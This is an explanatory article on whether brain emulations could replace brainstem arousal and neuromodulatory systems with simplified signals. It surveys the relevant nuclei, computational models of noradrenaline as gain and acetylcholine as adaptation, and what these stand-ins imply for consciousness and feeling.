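# Replacing brainstem arousal and neuromodulatory systems with simplified signals in brain emulations

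## What are the arousal systems, and what would replacing them mean?

A brain emulation is a computer model meant to reproduce the internal causal workings of a particular brain, not just its outward behaviour. Nobody has built one of a human brain. Modellers of mammalian brains have so far worked mostly on pieces of the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, and have paid little attention to the arousal systems, which are small groups of cells in the brainstem and at the base of the forebrain. These cells have long, branching fibres that reach most of the brain. They keep it awake and adjust how it works by releasing chemicals such as noradrenaline, serotonin and acetylcholine. A builder short of data might replace the cells with a few adjustable numbers, such as a noradrenaline level and a serotonin level. Whether such an emulation would be conscious, and whether anything would feel good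 or bad to it, depends on what the arousal systems contribute to experience, and neuroscientists and philosophers disagree about that.

### Why a builder might leave them out

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, define a simulation as a system that gives the same outputs for the same inputs by any means, and an emulation as one that does so by running the same internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail. By that standard, a carefully copied cortex with a few adjustable signals in place of a brainstem is a hybrid, an emulated cortex attached to a simulated arousal system. But one could choose a level at which the causal dynamics include the amount of noradrenaline in the cortex but not the cells that produce it, and the hybrid would then count as an emulation. The definition doesn't settle which level matters for feeling.

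The same report's minimum standard includes a set of interacting neuromodulation systems with feedback. A neuromodulator is a chemical that changes how neurons respond to their other inputs, whereas an ordinary transmitter simply excites or inhibits the next cell. The levels below that standard have several modulators, then one (such as dopamine), then none. Zanichelli and colleagues find that current models still largely omit neuromodulation.

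The arousal systems are so small that computing power is not the reason models leave them out. The nuclei that anatomists have counted contain somewhat under a million neurons in total, out of about 86 billion in the brain. A model could omit all of them and still pass the report's test for a "whole brain", which is 90% of the neurons. According to Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Jianfeng Feng's group at Fudan University has already run a much simplified model with all 86 billion neurons on a machine with 14,012 graphics processors. It ran about 120 times slower than real time, and another million neurons would make no noticeable difference to the computing power required.

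Builders lack data. The largest mammalian brain samples reconstructed down to single synapses are about a cubic millimetre each, one from mouse visual cortex and one from human temporal cortex. Electron microscopy, the usual method, shows the wiring but very little of the chemistry, such as which receptors a cell carries. Fluorescent sensors exist for only a small fraction of the brain's modulatory chemicals, and Schons knows of no reliable way to track them over longer periods. A builder with a good map of the cortex and poor information about everything that modulates it has an obvious reason to use a simplified signal. The experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) did not expect whole brain emulations soon, though the survey lists AI as something that could bring them forward.

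### The nuclei one by one

The brainstem is the stalk between the spinal cord and the rest of the brain. Its parts, from bottom to top, are the medulla, the pons and the midbrain. The thalamus sits above it and relays most of the signals going to the cortex.

The reticular formation is a loose network of cells running through the core of the brainstem, from the lower medulla to the top of the midbrain. It became known as a waking centre in the 1940s, when Giuseppe Moruzzi and Horace Magoun stimulated it in cats and saw the brain waves of an alert animal, as *Functions and Mechanisms of Sleep* recounts. Anatomists at first equated it with the whole "ascending reticular activating system". According to Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Circuit Mechanisms of Disorders of Consciousness and Potential Therapeutic Targets*, researchers turned their attention to distinct nuclei after later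 staining methods revealed them, some inside the reticular formation and some outside it, each rich in a particular chemical. The activating system still has no agreed border, so a single cell count for it would mean little, and it has no single transmitter. Its fibres run by a dorsal route to the thalamus and a ventral route to the hypothalamus and the basal forebrain. Yeo, Chang and Jang (2013), in *The Ascending Reticular Activating System from Pontine Reticular Formation to the Thalamus*, used a kind of MRI that follows the diffusion of water along nerve fibres to trace part of the dorsal route in 26 healthy people, from the reticular formation of the pons to the intralaminar nuclei, small cell groups within the thalamus.

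The locus coeruleus, a thin column of dark cells on each side of the upper pons, is the forebrain's source of noradrenaline. *The role of noradrenaline in cognition and cognitive disorders* places it about 3 mm from the midline and 1 mm beneath the fluid-filled fourth ventricle, and reports that more than 95% of its neurons make noradrenaline. Estimates of its neuron count vary widely. *Early neurone loss in Alzheimer's disease* (Arendt, Brückner and colleagues, 2015) found an average of about 17,500 in 19 healthy people with a mean age of 81. *Regenerating Locus Coeruleus‐Norepinephrine (LC‐NE) Function* gives 20,000 to 50,000, and *The mechanistic link between selective vulnerability of the locus coeruleus and neurodegeneration* cites an average of 98,000. Differences in method, in donor age and in whether a figure covers one side or both may explain part of the spread. Even the highest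 figure is small for a nucleus that reaches the cortex, the basal ganglia, the spinal cord and the hippocampus, a structure important for memory.

The locus coeruleus also doesn't act through noradrenaline alone. In *Phasic locus coeruleus activity enhances trace fear conditioning by increasing dopamine release*, Wilmot, Diniz and colleagues (2024) activated it in mice and found that both noradrenaline and dopamine rose in the hippocampus. The fear memory they tested depended on the dopamine, not the noradrenaline. They could not fully rule out that some of the dopamine was released indirectly, through other nuclei. Even so, the result is a problem for anyone building an emulation that treats the locus coeruleus as only a control for noradrenaline levels.

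The raphe nuclei lie along the midline of the brainstem and supply serotonin. According to *Deciphering the Functions of Raphe–Hippocampal Serotonergic and Glutamatergic Circuits*, the lower groups project to the cerebellum and spinal cord and the upper groups to the brainstem and forebrain. The upper groups are therefore the relevant ones here. *Cytoarchitecture of the human dorsal raphe nucleus* reports about 235,000 neurons in the dorsal raphe, averaged over four adult brains. Roughly two thirds of dorsal raphe neurons make serotonin and another quarter make GABA, an inhibitory transmitter, according to *Role of the Dorsal Raphe Nucleus in Pain Processing*. Lower down, in the pons, *Cytoarchitecture of serotonin-synthesizing neurons in the pontine tegmentum of the human brain* reports about 125,000 more serotonin neurons, about half of them in the median raphe. The dorsal raphe projects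 heavily to limbic regions involved in stress and anxiety, and the median raphe to the hippocampus.

One of the brain's two sources of acetylcholine is in the brainstem, where the pedunculopontine and laterodorsal tegmental nuclei sit near the junction of the pons and midbrain. They project to the thalamus, the basal ganglia and the basal forebrain. Zhou and colleagues review newer animal experiments in which researchers switched on one cell type at a time. Neighbouring cells that release glutamate produced sustained wakefulness, while the acetylcholine cells, which textbooks had credited with waking the brain, mainly promoted REM sleep, the phase richest in dreams. An emulation that represented this region only by a "brainstem acetylcholine" signal would leave out the cells that seem to contribute most to wakefulness.

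The cortex gets its acetylcholine from the basal forebrain, which lies near the underside of the brain, below the basal ganglia, and is not part of the brainstem. In adult primates it is the cortex's only source, according to *Is There a Canonical Cortical Circuit for the Cholinergic System?*. Its largest group of acetylcholine neurons is the nucleus basalis of Meynert. Arendt and colleagues counted about 169,000 acetylcholine neurons in that nucleus and its neighbours, while *Vascular dementia and the cholinergic pathways* gives the nucleus basalis alone about 200,000 neurons in each hemisphere. *Nucleus basalis of Meynert revisited* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2015) summarises tracing work in macaques in which the front of the nucleus projected to the cingulate cortex and amygdala, among other regions, and the back projected to the upper and foremost parts of the temporal lobe. Nobody has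 confirmed the same layout in people.

Unlike the other arousal systems, the parabrachial nucleus, in the upper rear part of the pons, has no distinctive transmitter whose level a builder could set. Its cells mainly release glutamate, the brain's ordinary excitatory transmitter. Activating it keeps animals awake, and Zhou and colleagues report that the animals don't sleep extra afterwards to make up for it. Its fibres take both ascending routes, but it is unclear which one carries the waking effect, because the same review attributes the effect to the projection to the basal forebrain in one place and only to the dorsal route in another.

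Any builder should also account for two more cell groups, though they are less central here. The ventral tegmental area of the midbrain supplies dopamine, and the tuberomammillary nucleus of the hypothalamus supplies histamine.

The periaqueductal gray is a sleeve of grey matter around the narrow canal that runs through the midbrain. It is not an arousal nucleus, but it takes part in defensive behaviour and pain control, and some theories of feeling give it a central place. *A review of descending pain modulation in humans* describes a likely pathway from the cortex through the periaqueductal gray to the locus coeruleus and on to the spinal cord. The dorsal raphe, which contains serotonin cells, lies inside the lower part of the periaqueductal gray with no natural gap between them, so it is difficult for the builder of an emulation to remove one and keep the other.

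### How the chemicals act

At an ordinary synapse, one neuron releases a transmitter into a gap 20 to 30 nanometres wide, and the cell on the other side responds within milliseconds. Neuromodulators can work this way too, but they can also drift out of the gap and act on many cells farther away, which is called diffuse or volume release. Noradrenaline does both, according to *Neuropeptides as transmitters and regulators of the locus coeruleus noradrenergic system*. *Stereological Assessment of Locus Coeruleus in the Mouse* compares it to a local hormone that acts on the brain's immune cells and blood flow. Serotonin, dopamine and noradrenaline mostly bind to receptors that start a chain of reactions inside the cell, so their effects begin and fade slowly. Glutamate and, at its nicotinic receptors, acetylcholine act fast because they open channels directly.

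The argument for replacing a neuromodulatory system with a single adjustable signal depends mostly on volume release, in which a chemical spreads through a region instead of reaching only specific cells. If the chemical spreads evenly, its concentration is a fair description of what the cells there receive. The more targeted the release is, the less accurately one number describes it.

The timing of spikes matters too. Neurons of the locus coeruleus fire steadily ("tonic" firing) at roughly 0 to 2 spikes a second in drowsiness and sleep and 3 to 10 at higher arousal. They also fire short bursts at 10 to 20 spikes a second when something striking happens. In *Tonic and burst-like locus coeruleus stimulation distinctly shift network activity*, Grimm, Duss and colleagues (2024) used light to drive the locus coeruleus of mice either steadily at 3 pulses a second or in bursts at 15, with the same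 total number of pulses. The bursts widened the pupils and raised the noradrenaline signal in the hippocampus about a fifth more than steady stimulation did. They also shifted activity across the brain towards sensory processing, whereas steady stimulation engaged regions that combine information. A stand-in that tracks only the average firing rate would miss these differences.

### Wakefulness, awareness and feeling

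Clinicians divide consciousness into wakefulness and awareness (having experiences), based on observations of patients. *Advances in understanding and treating disorders of consciousness caused by brainstem injury* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes coma as the absence of both. Patients in a vegetative state have periods of wakefulness but, as far as doctors can tell, no awareness. Minimally conscious patients show fluctuating but reproducible signs of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes or obeying a command. Wakefulness doesn't require a cortex, since dogs, cats, rats and mice continue to wake and sleep after surgeons remove it. Cycling on time between sleeping and waking activity is therefore very weak evidence that an emulation experiences anything.

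The arousal systems are usually thought to handle wakefulness and the cortex awareness, but their anatomy is less separate than this division suggests. *Researchers Map Neural Connections Key to Wakefulness in the Human Brain* (Bertagnolli, 2024) reports on a study led by Brian Edlow and Hannah Kinney, who mapped the arousal network in three donated brains because scanning a living person in enough detail to show the fibres would take too long. In functional scans of 84 healthy volunteers, they then found that the arousal network is linked to the default mode network, a set of mainly cortical regions associated with awareness, with the dopamine-rich ventral tegmental area as the hub. We would expect such a link whether the arousal systems merely supply the cortex or do more.

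Affect is the pleasant or unpleasant side of experience, such as pain, fear or contentment. It differs from being awake, but the two depend on some of the same brain systems. As steady firing increases in the locus coeruleus, which releases noradrenaline, animals go from drowsy to exploratory and engaged, and then to agitated and anxious. A builder who turns up noradrenaline to keep an emulation attentive may also make it anxious, if it feels anything.

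Much of the disagreement about replacing these systems comes down to whether they are enabling conditions for consciousness or constituents of it. An enabling condition must be in place for something to occur but is not part of it, whereas a constituent is part of it. When a string quartet plays in a village hall, the caretaker's work of unlocking the door and lighting the stove is an enabling condition for the music, and the cellist's playing is a constituent. Losing either person would stop the performance, so a loss of consciousness after brainstem damage cannot by itself show which role the brainstem plays. Substitution is more revealing, because an automatic lock and a thermostat could replace the caretaker without changing the music, but a machine that hums one steady note could not replace the cellist without changing it.

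If the arousal systems only enable experience, a few sensible numbers might be enough to replace them. If they are part of the experience itself, those numbers would change it or remove part of it. Their role may also differ between experiences. For example, a surge of noradrenaline could merely enable someone to see a red door, but be part of the experience of being startled when the door slams.

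### Four ways to replace them

An emulation that does not model an arousal system neuron by neuron needs a stand-in, which can be crude or elaborate. A sudden loud noise is a useful test for comparing stand-ins, partly because the real locus coeruleus's response to it has been measured well. Wilmot and colleagues played tones of 55 to 95 decibels to four mice and recorded a brief response at every level, with the largest at 95. In another group that heard the same 85-decibel tone over three days, the response shrank as the tone became familiar. Mice that received a foot shock after each tone on the first day responded to the tone much more strongly, but the difference was gone on the following days, when the shocks had stopped. The response therefore depends on how loud the sound is, how familiar it is and what it has come to predict.

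Now suppose that a door slams in the emulation's virtual house.

A fixed setting holds each neuromodulator at one constant value. The sound of a slamming door still travels from the virtual ear to the auditory cortex, and the emulation may well hear and recognise it. But there is no surge of noradrenaline to sharpen its senses or strengthen its memory of the moment. Its neuromodulator levels would also not rise and fall with sleep and waking.

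With a scheduled setting, the values rise in the morning and fall at night, whatever is happening around the emulation. At noon, the slam has the same effect as it would under a fixed setting. At three in the morning, a fire alarm would not raise the values from their night-time level, so the emulation could sleep through it.

A responsive global signal computes one brain-wide value per neuromodulator from the emulation's current state. The builder might compare the auditory cortex's input with its prediction, and raise noradrenaline for a second or so when the mismatch is large. This emulation can wake up, and its response to repeated slams can fade if the calculation uses something that changes with familiarity. If the values for the different modulators also influence one another, the design arguably satisfies the literal wording of the feedback requirement set by Zanichelli and colleagues,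 but not their demand for an accurate map of the connections. Every region receives the same value for each modulator at the same instant. Regions could still react differently because they carry different receptors, and Grimm and colleagues think that receptor distribution probably accounts for some of the real system's regional precision. The emulation would need those receptors in its model of the cortex, and wiring diagrams mostly lack that kind of molecular detail.

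A local stand-in gives each target region the signal that the real nucleus would have sent there, without modelling the nucleus's neurons. When a door slams, the hippocampus receives a pulse of noradrenaline, with the accompanying dopamine, and the sensory areas receive their own pulses, each at the right time and in the right amount. A local stand-in is much harder to build than a dial, because it needs the same inputs as the locus coeruleus to reproduce the effects of loudness, familiarity and learned danger, and it must be fitted to recordings that do not yet exist for any human brain.

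Full emulation models the cells. When a door slams, the signal reaches the neurons of the locus coeruleus through their own inputs, and they fire a burst that releases noradrenaline. The raphe and the parabrachial nucleus each respond differently, the nuclei act on one another and on the periaqueductal gray, and some of the output runs down towards the spinal cord. With a perfect local stand-in, the cortex would receive the same signals as in full emulation. The two designs would differ only in whether anything resembling a brainstem had been active when the door slammed.

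## How can an arousal system be reduced to a few numbers?

A stand-in for an arousal system produces values, such as a noradrenaline level of 0.7, which affect the model of the cortex only if its equations include them. A fixed setting and a responsive global signal differ in where the value comes from, but in both cases the builder must also decide what the value does to the cells that receive it. Computational neuroscientists have several options. They can make neurons respond more steeply to their input, make their firing decline more slowly under steady input, or leave neurons out and treat each chemical as a setting in a learning algorithm.

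### Noradrenaline as gain

Modellers usually describe how neurons turn input into firing with an S-shaped curve. Weak input produces almost no firing, strong input produces the maximum, and in between is a stretch where a small change in input makes a large difference. Gain is the steepness of that stretch. Shine, Aburn and colleagues (2018), in *The modulation of neural gain facilitates a transition*, wrote the curve as

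S = 1 / (1 + e^(−σ(V − m)))

Here V is the average voltage of a brain region, m is the voltage at the middle of the curve, S is the firing rate the region passes on to others (as a fraction of its maximum), and σ is the gain. Suppose one region is one unit above m and another is one unit below it. With σ at 0.2, their outputs are 0.55 and 0.45, which are hard to tell apart in a noisy brain. With σ at 1, the outputs are 0.73 and 0.27. Higher gain therefore strengthens the busy region's signal and weakens the quiet region's, rather than raising both.

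Shine and colleagues' model has 76 regions and takes its wiring from a database of connections in the macaque brain. Each region is a noisy oscillator that receives the delayed output of the regions connected to it, multiplied by a separate parameter for excitability. They ran the model at many combinations of gain and excitability. In each run, they gave all 76 regions the same gain and the same excitability, because the fibres of the locus coeruleus spread widely through the cortex.

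At low settings, each region mostly followed its own noise. When gain rose past a certain point, the regions abruptly began large, synchronized oscillations. The simulated brain scans also changed, from a network of fairly separate clusters to one with stronger links between clusters. These links were strongest when gain was high and excitability was intermediate.

The single σ affected regions differently. A region is on the steep part of its curve only when its voltage is near m, so the gain it achieves depends on input from its neighbours. Near the abrupt change, a group of 22 highly connected regions, notably frontal and parietal ones, achieved more gain than the rest. The wiring of the cortex therefore produces some regional variety even when the signal is the same across the brain, and an emulation with an accurate cortex would reproduce that variety without extra work.

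The model cannot establish that σ is noradrenaline, because it contains no locus coeruleus. Shine and colleagues call a direct link between gain and the noradrenergic system probably an oversimplification. They expect the thalamus and fast-spiking inhibitory cells to affect gain too, and they think noradrenaline probably also changes excitability. The evidence from living people is indirect. Munn, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *The ascending arousal system shapes neural dynamics*, used functional brain scans to look for bursts of activity in the locus coeruleus and basal forebrain, and found that changes in cortical dynamics and network structure were closely timed to these bursts. In experienced meditators, the changes associated with the locus coeruleus accompanied internal shifts in awareness. This is roughly what the gain hypothesis predicts, but a correlation in time does not show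 that gain was the mechanism.

### Acetylcholine as reduced adaptation

Many excitatory neurons fire rapidly when an input arrives and then slow down even though the input continues. This spike-frequency adaptation depends partly on potassium flowing out of the cell, which makes further spikes less likely. Acetylcholine and some other neuromodulators tend to close the channels that let this potassium out, so neurons adapt less in waking than in deep sleep, when levels of these neuromodulators are lower.

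Goldman, Kusch and colleagues (2023), in *A comprehensive neural simulation of slow-wave sleep and highly responsive wakefulness dynamics*, made this one effect the whole difference between sleeping and waking in a model of the human cortex. They began with single neurons. In a slightly simplified notation, each excitatory neuron follows

c dv/dt = g(E − v) + gΔ e^((v − v_T)/Δ) − w + I

dw/dt = −w/τ, with w rising by b at every spike

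The voltage is v, and c is the cell's capacitance, which determines how quickly the voltage can change. The leak term, g(E − v), pulls the voltage towards its resting value E. The exponential term produces the upstroke of a spike once v passes the threshold v_T, and Δ determines how sharp the upstroke is. I is the current arriving from other cells. The adaptation current, w, opposes I and fades with a time constant τ of half a second.

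The parameter b represents neuromodulation. At b = 0 the cell never adapts. At b = 60 picoamperes (trillionths of an ampere), a cell that kept firing 10 times a second would build up an average adaptation current of 60 × 10 × 0.5 = 300 picoamperes. This much adaptation strongly suppresses firing, because with the model's values for leak and threshold, a resting cell needs only about 110 picoamperes of steady input to start firing. The model's inhibitory cells do not adapt.

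A network of 10,000 such neurons fires irregularly but continuously when b is 0. When b is 60, it alternates between periods of activity and near silence, as the cortex does in deep sleep. To model the whole cortex, Goldman and colleagues replaced each local network with equations for the average firing rates of its excitatory and inhibitory cells and the average adaptation. They used one set of equations for each of 68 cortical regions and linked the regions according to nerve tracts traced in a scan of one person's brain, with longer delays for longer tracts. The model has no brainstem or basal forebrain and represents their influence only through the value of b.

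Each region has two levels of activity at which it can settle, one active and one almost silent. With b at 0, every region fluctuates around the active level, the regions are out of step with one another, and the strongest rhythm is near 10 cycles a second, as in a person who is awake and resting. With b at 60, the following happens instead:

1. The excitatory cells fire at the active level, and each spike adds to the adaptation current.
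2. The current grows until the region can no longer stay at the active level, and activity collapses to near silence.
3. With almost no spikes to replenish it, the adaptation current fades.
4. Random input is then enough to push the region back to the active level, and the cycle starts again.

The result is a slow wave, with most of its power below about 5 cycles a second, and activity synchronises across the cortex. The wiring also contributes to the pattern. In the sleep-like state, the lead or lag between regions was most consistent when they were about 65 millimetres apart, which suggests waves travelling across the cortex. When Goldman and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths, this peak in consistency disappeared. They also ran the model with 675,840 combinations of five parameters, and found that raising b produced a sharp change from waking-like to slow-wave activity over a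 wide range of connection strengths and time scales.

They then copied an experiment from human research that sends a magnetic pulse through the skull and records how the cortex responds. They simulated the pulse by increasing the input to the right premotor cortex for 50 milliseconds, and repeated this 40 times in each condition. In the sleep-like state, the pulse produced a large, simple response that stayed close to where it began. In the waking-like state, the response was weaker but lasted longer and reached more of the cortex.

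The perturbational complexity index puts a number on this difference. For each region and each moment after the pulse, the investigators write 1 if activity exceeds a threshold based on activity before the pulse, and 0 if it doesn't. They string the digits together and count how many distinct "words" a compression algorithm needs to describe the string. If only one region responds, or if all of them rise and fall together, the string is repetitive and the count is low. Dividing the count by the string's entropy corrects for how often the digit is 1:

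index = LZ / H, where H = −p₀ log₂ p₀ − p₁ log₂ p₁

LZ is the number of words, and p₀ and p₁ are the proportions of 0s and 1s. Goldman and colleagues calculated the index at b = 0, 20, 40 and 60 picoamperes. It was still high at 40 and fell sharply between 40 and 60. The index is similarly lower in sleeping people than in waking ones. If b is used as a dial, an error of 20 picoamperes could therefore be almost harmless in one part of the range and put the cortex to sleep in another.

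Goldman and colleagues say the averaged equations become imprecise when b is above 100 picoamperes, and also for fast rhythms such as gamma waves (40 to 80 cycles a second) and spindles, the short bursts that occur in lighter sleep. They add that the model is probably unsuitable for studying the small, short-lived groups of neurons that are likely to carry the brain's information. The model represents the overall state of the cortex but not specific perceptions or memories, such as seeing a door or remembering a face.

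*Spatiotemporal Patterns of Adaptation-Induced Slow Oscillations in a Whole-Brain Model* also represents more acetylcholine as a lower value of b. Ramaswamy, Colangelo and Markram (2018), in *Data-Driven Modeling of Cholinergic Modulation of Neural Microcircuits*, worked at a much smaller scale, using the Blue Brain Project's detailed model of a small piece of cortical tissue. They added simplified descriptions of how different levels of acetylcholine affect many types of neuron and synapse. In their preliminary simulations, acetylcholine desynchronised the cortex, as had long been observed, although they had not tuned the model to produce that result. This is somewhat better evidence than a model with one adjustable parameter can give, because the effect on the network emerged from separate data about cells and synapses.

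A single setting gives Goldman's simulated cortex two main states, but a sleeping person goes through more than two. In REM sleep, for example, the cortex is highly active. The model in *Python/NEURON code for simulating biophysically realistic thalamocortical dynamics during sleep* includes the thalamus, and users move it between waking, two stages of non-REM sleep and REM sleep by changing three settings, for acetylcholine, histamine and GABA. If an emulation changed those settings on a schedule, its cortex would produce a plausible night of brain waves.

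### Waking patterns and consciousness

Goldman and colleagues call the model's states "wake-like" and "sleep-like". They note that the measures that change with b, such as synchrony and the complexity index, are neural correlates of consciousness, meaning that in people they differ between conscious and unconscious states. They don't claim that changing this single number can make a cortex conscious.

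A high complexity index in a computer model is compatible with the model having no experiences. At any moment, this model's state consists of three numbers for each of 68 regions, 204 in all, plus the recent activity still travelling along the tracts. It has no senses, memory or body. Hardly anyone would think it had experiences, yet its complexity index rises and falls as a person's does.

The index is still useful as a clinical tool. Researchers established its value by comparing people in different states, and a doctor can assume that an unresponsive patient has the same kind of brain as those people. That assumption fails for the 68-region model, which shares little with a human cortex beyond its large-scale wiring. It would be much more reasonable for a detailed emulation of a particular person's cortex, so a high index there would deserve more weight.

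Even then, the index could not show whether the arousal systems matter beyond their effect on the state of the cortex, because it depends only on how the cortex responds to a pulse. An emulation with b fixed at 0 could score as awake day and night, and one with a fully modelled basal forebrain that released acetylcholine in response to events could get the same score. If some part of experience depended on activity in the nuclei themselves, an emulation could lack that part without any change in its score.

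These models are even further from reproducing affect. Someone enjoying a meal and someone in pain both show a waking pattern, and neither σ nor b represents how pleasant or unpleasant a state is.

### Neuromodulators as settings for learning

In 2002 the computational neuroscientist Kenji Doya proposed a way of assigning numbers to neuromodulators that does involve good and bad outcomes, though it has no neurons in it. He started from reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science in which a program learns by trial and error how to obtain more reward. Physiologists had already found that dopamine cells appear to signal a reward prediction error, which is the difference between how well things went and how well the animal expected them to go. *Neuromodulatory Systems and Their Interactions*, a review of such theories, explains how the error drives learning. In its standard form, the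 calculation is

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

V(now) ← V(now) + αδ

The reward just received is r, the reward the learner expects from a situation is V, and the error is δ. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much future rewards count, and the learning rate α determines how much one error changes the expectation.

According to OIST's *Chapter 9. Meta-Learning*, Doya proposed that dopamine carries δ, serotonin sets γ, acetylcholine sets α, and noradrenaline sets a fourth quantity, β, which controls how random the learner's choices are. (OIST is the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, where Doya works.) In reinforcement learning, programmers tune γ, α and β to suit the task. Doya suggested that the brain tunes them itself by broadcasting a chemical for each.

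A choice between two options shows what β does. Suppose that the learner values option A at 1.0 and option B at 0.8. Under the softmax rule, the probability of choosing A is

P(A) = e^(βQ_A) / (e^(βQ_A) + e^(βQ_B))

where Q_A and Q_B are the two values. At β = 0 the learner chooses at random. At β = 1 it chooses A 55% of the time, and at β = 10 it does so 88% of the time. Its opinion of the options is the same throughout. Physicists would recognise β as an inverse temperature, since a high temperature makes things more random. A low β isn't necessarily a fault, because a learner that always chose A would never find out if B had improved.

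Now suppose the learner tries B, receives 1.0 instead of the expected 0.8, and the episode ends, so there is no next situation to count. The error δ is 0.2. With α at 0.1, the value of B rises to 0.82, and with α at 0.5 it rises to 0.90. A high learning rate helps when the world has changed, but it also makes the learner forget old experience faster. OIST gives the rule of thumb that a learning rate of 1/N averages over roughly the last N outcomes.

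The discount rate, γ, matters when a reward is delayed. A reward of 1 that is 20 steps away is worth about 0.12 now when γ is 0.9, and about 0.82 when γ is 0.99. If serotonin controls γ, a drop in serotonin could make an animal abandon a long wait for food without changing how much it wants the food.

Some experiments support this last idea. According to OIST, Miyazaki and colleagues found in 2011 that serotonin cells in the dorsal raphe fire more while rats wait for food or water, and several laboratories later found that activating such cells with light made animals more willing to wait for a delayed reward. But the same cells also seem to be involved in switching choices when the rewarded option changes. In 2021 Grossman and colleagues proposed that serotonin tracks recent prediction errors and so helps set the learning rate, a role Doya had assigned to acetylcholine.

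Noradrenaline has a similar problem, because a single level cannot represent both a high and a low β. Brief bursts in the locus coeruleus may help an animal settle on the best response, which fits a high β, while steady activity may promote trying other options, which fits a low one. Yu and Dayan suggested in 2005 that acetylcholine represents uncertainty the animal has learned to expect, and noradrenaline represents uncertainty that takes it by surprise. The general idea that neuromodulators adjust how the brain learns and chooses has held up better than any particular list of which chemical does what.

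Gain and inverse temperature look like two separate proposals about noradrenaline, but with two options they have the same mathematical form. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by e^(βQ_A) gives

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(Q_A − Q_B)))

This is the same S-shaped curve, with β in place of σ. If two groups of neurons represented the two options and competed according to a curve of this shape, raising their gain would make the choice less random. Whether real circuits choose this way is an empirical question, and gain spread across 76 interacting regions has effects, such as the abrupt synchronisation, that no choice rule captures.

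In Doya's scheme, serotonin sets γ, but an emulated cortex has no γ to set. A reinforcement learning program has γ in a line of code that can be changed, whereas in an emulated cortex any discounting of the future would come from the combined activity of millions of neurons and synapses. The builder would still need something like σ or b for each chemical to describe its effect on cells. The scheme could help with the calculation inside a responsive global signal. It suggests, for example, that acetylcholine should rise when the emulation needs to learn quickly.

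### One control parameter or several

*Neuromodulatory control of complex adaptive dynamics in the brain* (Shine, 2023) argues generally for treating the arousal systems as controls, and compares them to the temperature of a magnet. When iron is hot, its tiny magnetic domains point in random directions and the iron as a whole is not magnetic, but when it is cool, the domains line up and stay that way. At a critical temperature in between, they form patches of every size, and a weak external magnetic field can reorganise the whole piece. Temperature is a control parameter, a single quantity that determines how all the domains behave together without specifying what any one of them does.

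Shine argues that a control parameter in the brain would have to reach large parts of the system it controls, involve far fewer elements than that system, and change how readily that system's elements respond to input. The arousal systems meet all three conditions. He proposes that they keep the cortex close to a critical point, where signals neither die out immediately nor grow into runaway activity, and move it nearer to or farther from that point as the situation requires.

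If this is right, it supports using simplified stand-ins. A magnet behaves the same whether a gas flame or an electric coil heats it, and a cortex might behave the same whether a nucleus or a few lines of code adjusted its gain. The comparison is imperfect because the magnet doesn't affect its heat source, whereas the cortex and many other regions send signals back to the arousal nuclei. A fixed or scheduled setting would remove that feedback, and a responsive global signal would have to imitate it.

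Shine also asks why the brain has so many of these chemicals, when it could have used one signal and given each region different receptors for it. He suggests that separate chemicals allow the brain to switch between modes of processing, and that they can favour circuits with different layouts, such as the cortex and the cerebellum. In the thalamus, for example, acetylcholine and noradrenaline both move relay cells from the burst firing typical of deep sleep to the steady firing typical of waking. But acetylcholine quietens the reticular nucleus, a thin layer of inhibitory cells around the thalamus, while noradrenaline excites it. A builder who merged the two chemicals into a single "arousal" value would get one of these effects wrong. Shine adds that the locus coeruleus, dorsal raphe and histamine cells have the most diffuse projections, while the dopamine and acetylcholine systems are more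 targeted, so a single value for the whole brain approximates the first group better than the second.

Most whole-brain models keep their control parameters fixed for the whole run, but modellers have also begun to vary them during a run. Pathak and Battaglia (2026), in *Arousal-driven critical roaming reproduces human functional connectivity dynamics*, compared a fixed-parameter model with versions in which one brain-wide parameter drifted randomly around a baseline, to imitate slow changes in arousal. They fitted the models to 200 scans of people at rest and looked at how the pattern of correlations between regions changed over time.

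The versions with a drifting parameter fitted better, even after a penalty for their extra parameters. Most of the improvement came from rare events, in which the pattern of correlations either changed abruptly or hardly changed for a while. Versions with a fixed parameter matched the average pattern of correlations over a whole scan about as well overall. This average connectivity is the traditional benchmark for whole-brain models, so a builder who relied on it could wrongly conclude that a fixed setting was adequate.

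The study gives less guidance on which parameter should represent arousal. Pathak and Battaglia tried four, including the strength of connections between regions and the amount of background noise. All four gave a similar overall fit, but varying connection strength best predicted features not used for fitting. They describe their arousal signal as a simplified abstraction and report that changing all regions at once makes the regions more positively correlated than they should be. Their signal is also random, so unlike a responsive global signal, it would not react to events such as a door slamming.

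Models in which receptor densities vary by region address the problem of uniform effects, but a builder also needs to know what each chemical does to each type of cell. In 2026, *A new modelling framework reveals how neuromodulators reshape brain activity*, from the European brain data and simulation research platform EBRAINS, described an open library that begins to provide this information. Guarino, Carannante and Destexhe collected published electrical recordings from seven types of neuron in five regions of the human and rodent nervous system, with and without one of five neuromodulators. They fitted each case with the same kind of neuron equations that Goldman and colleagues used. The library's software searches systematically for the parameters, which modellers had often adjusted by hand, and others can apply it to new recordings.

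Carannante says that the effects fall into two groups. A neuromodulator can switch a neuron to a different type of activity, or it can scale the neuron's existing activity up or down. This is encouraging for simplification, because much of the chemistry inside the cell may reduce to a modest shift in a few parameters. But scaling and switching need different treatment in an emulation. If a chemical only scales a cell's response, a value that is 10% too high should make the response slightly too strong. Near a switching point, the same error could put the cell into the wrong type of activity. Seven types of neuron are also only a small start on a human brain. The library describes a chemical's effect once it has arrived, but not when and where a nucleus would have released it.

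### What emulation projects do

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, the first detailed plan for emulating a human brain, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) wrote that "modelling all modulatory interactions is probably crucial", because neuromodulation affects mood, consciousness, learning and perception. They meant quantitative models, not just a list of the chemicals involved, and they called this a sizeable challenge. At the time, researchers knew of about 10 major transmitters and more than 200 neuromodulators. Sandberg and Bostrom expected about 50 more transmitters to be discovered, based on the number of receptors whose chemical partner was still unknown. Four numbers, one each for noradrenaline, serotonin, dopamine and acetylcholine, would cover a small part of that list, although probably an important part for arousal.

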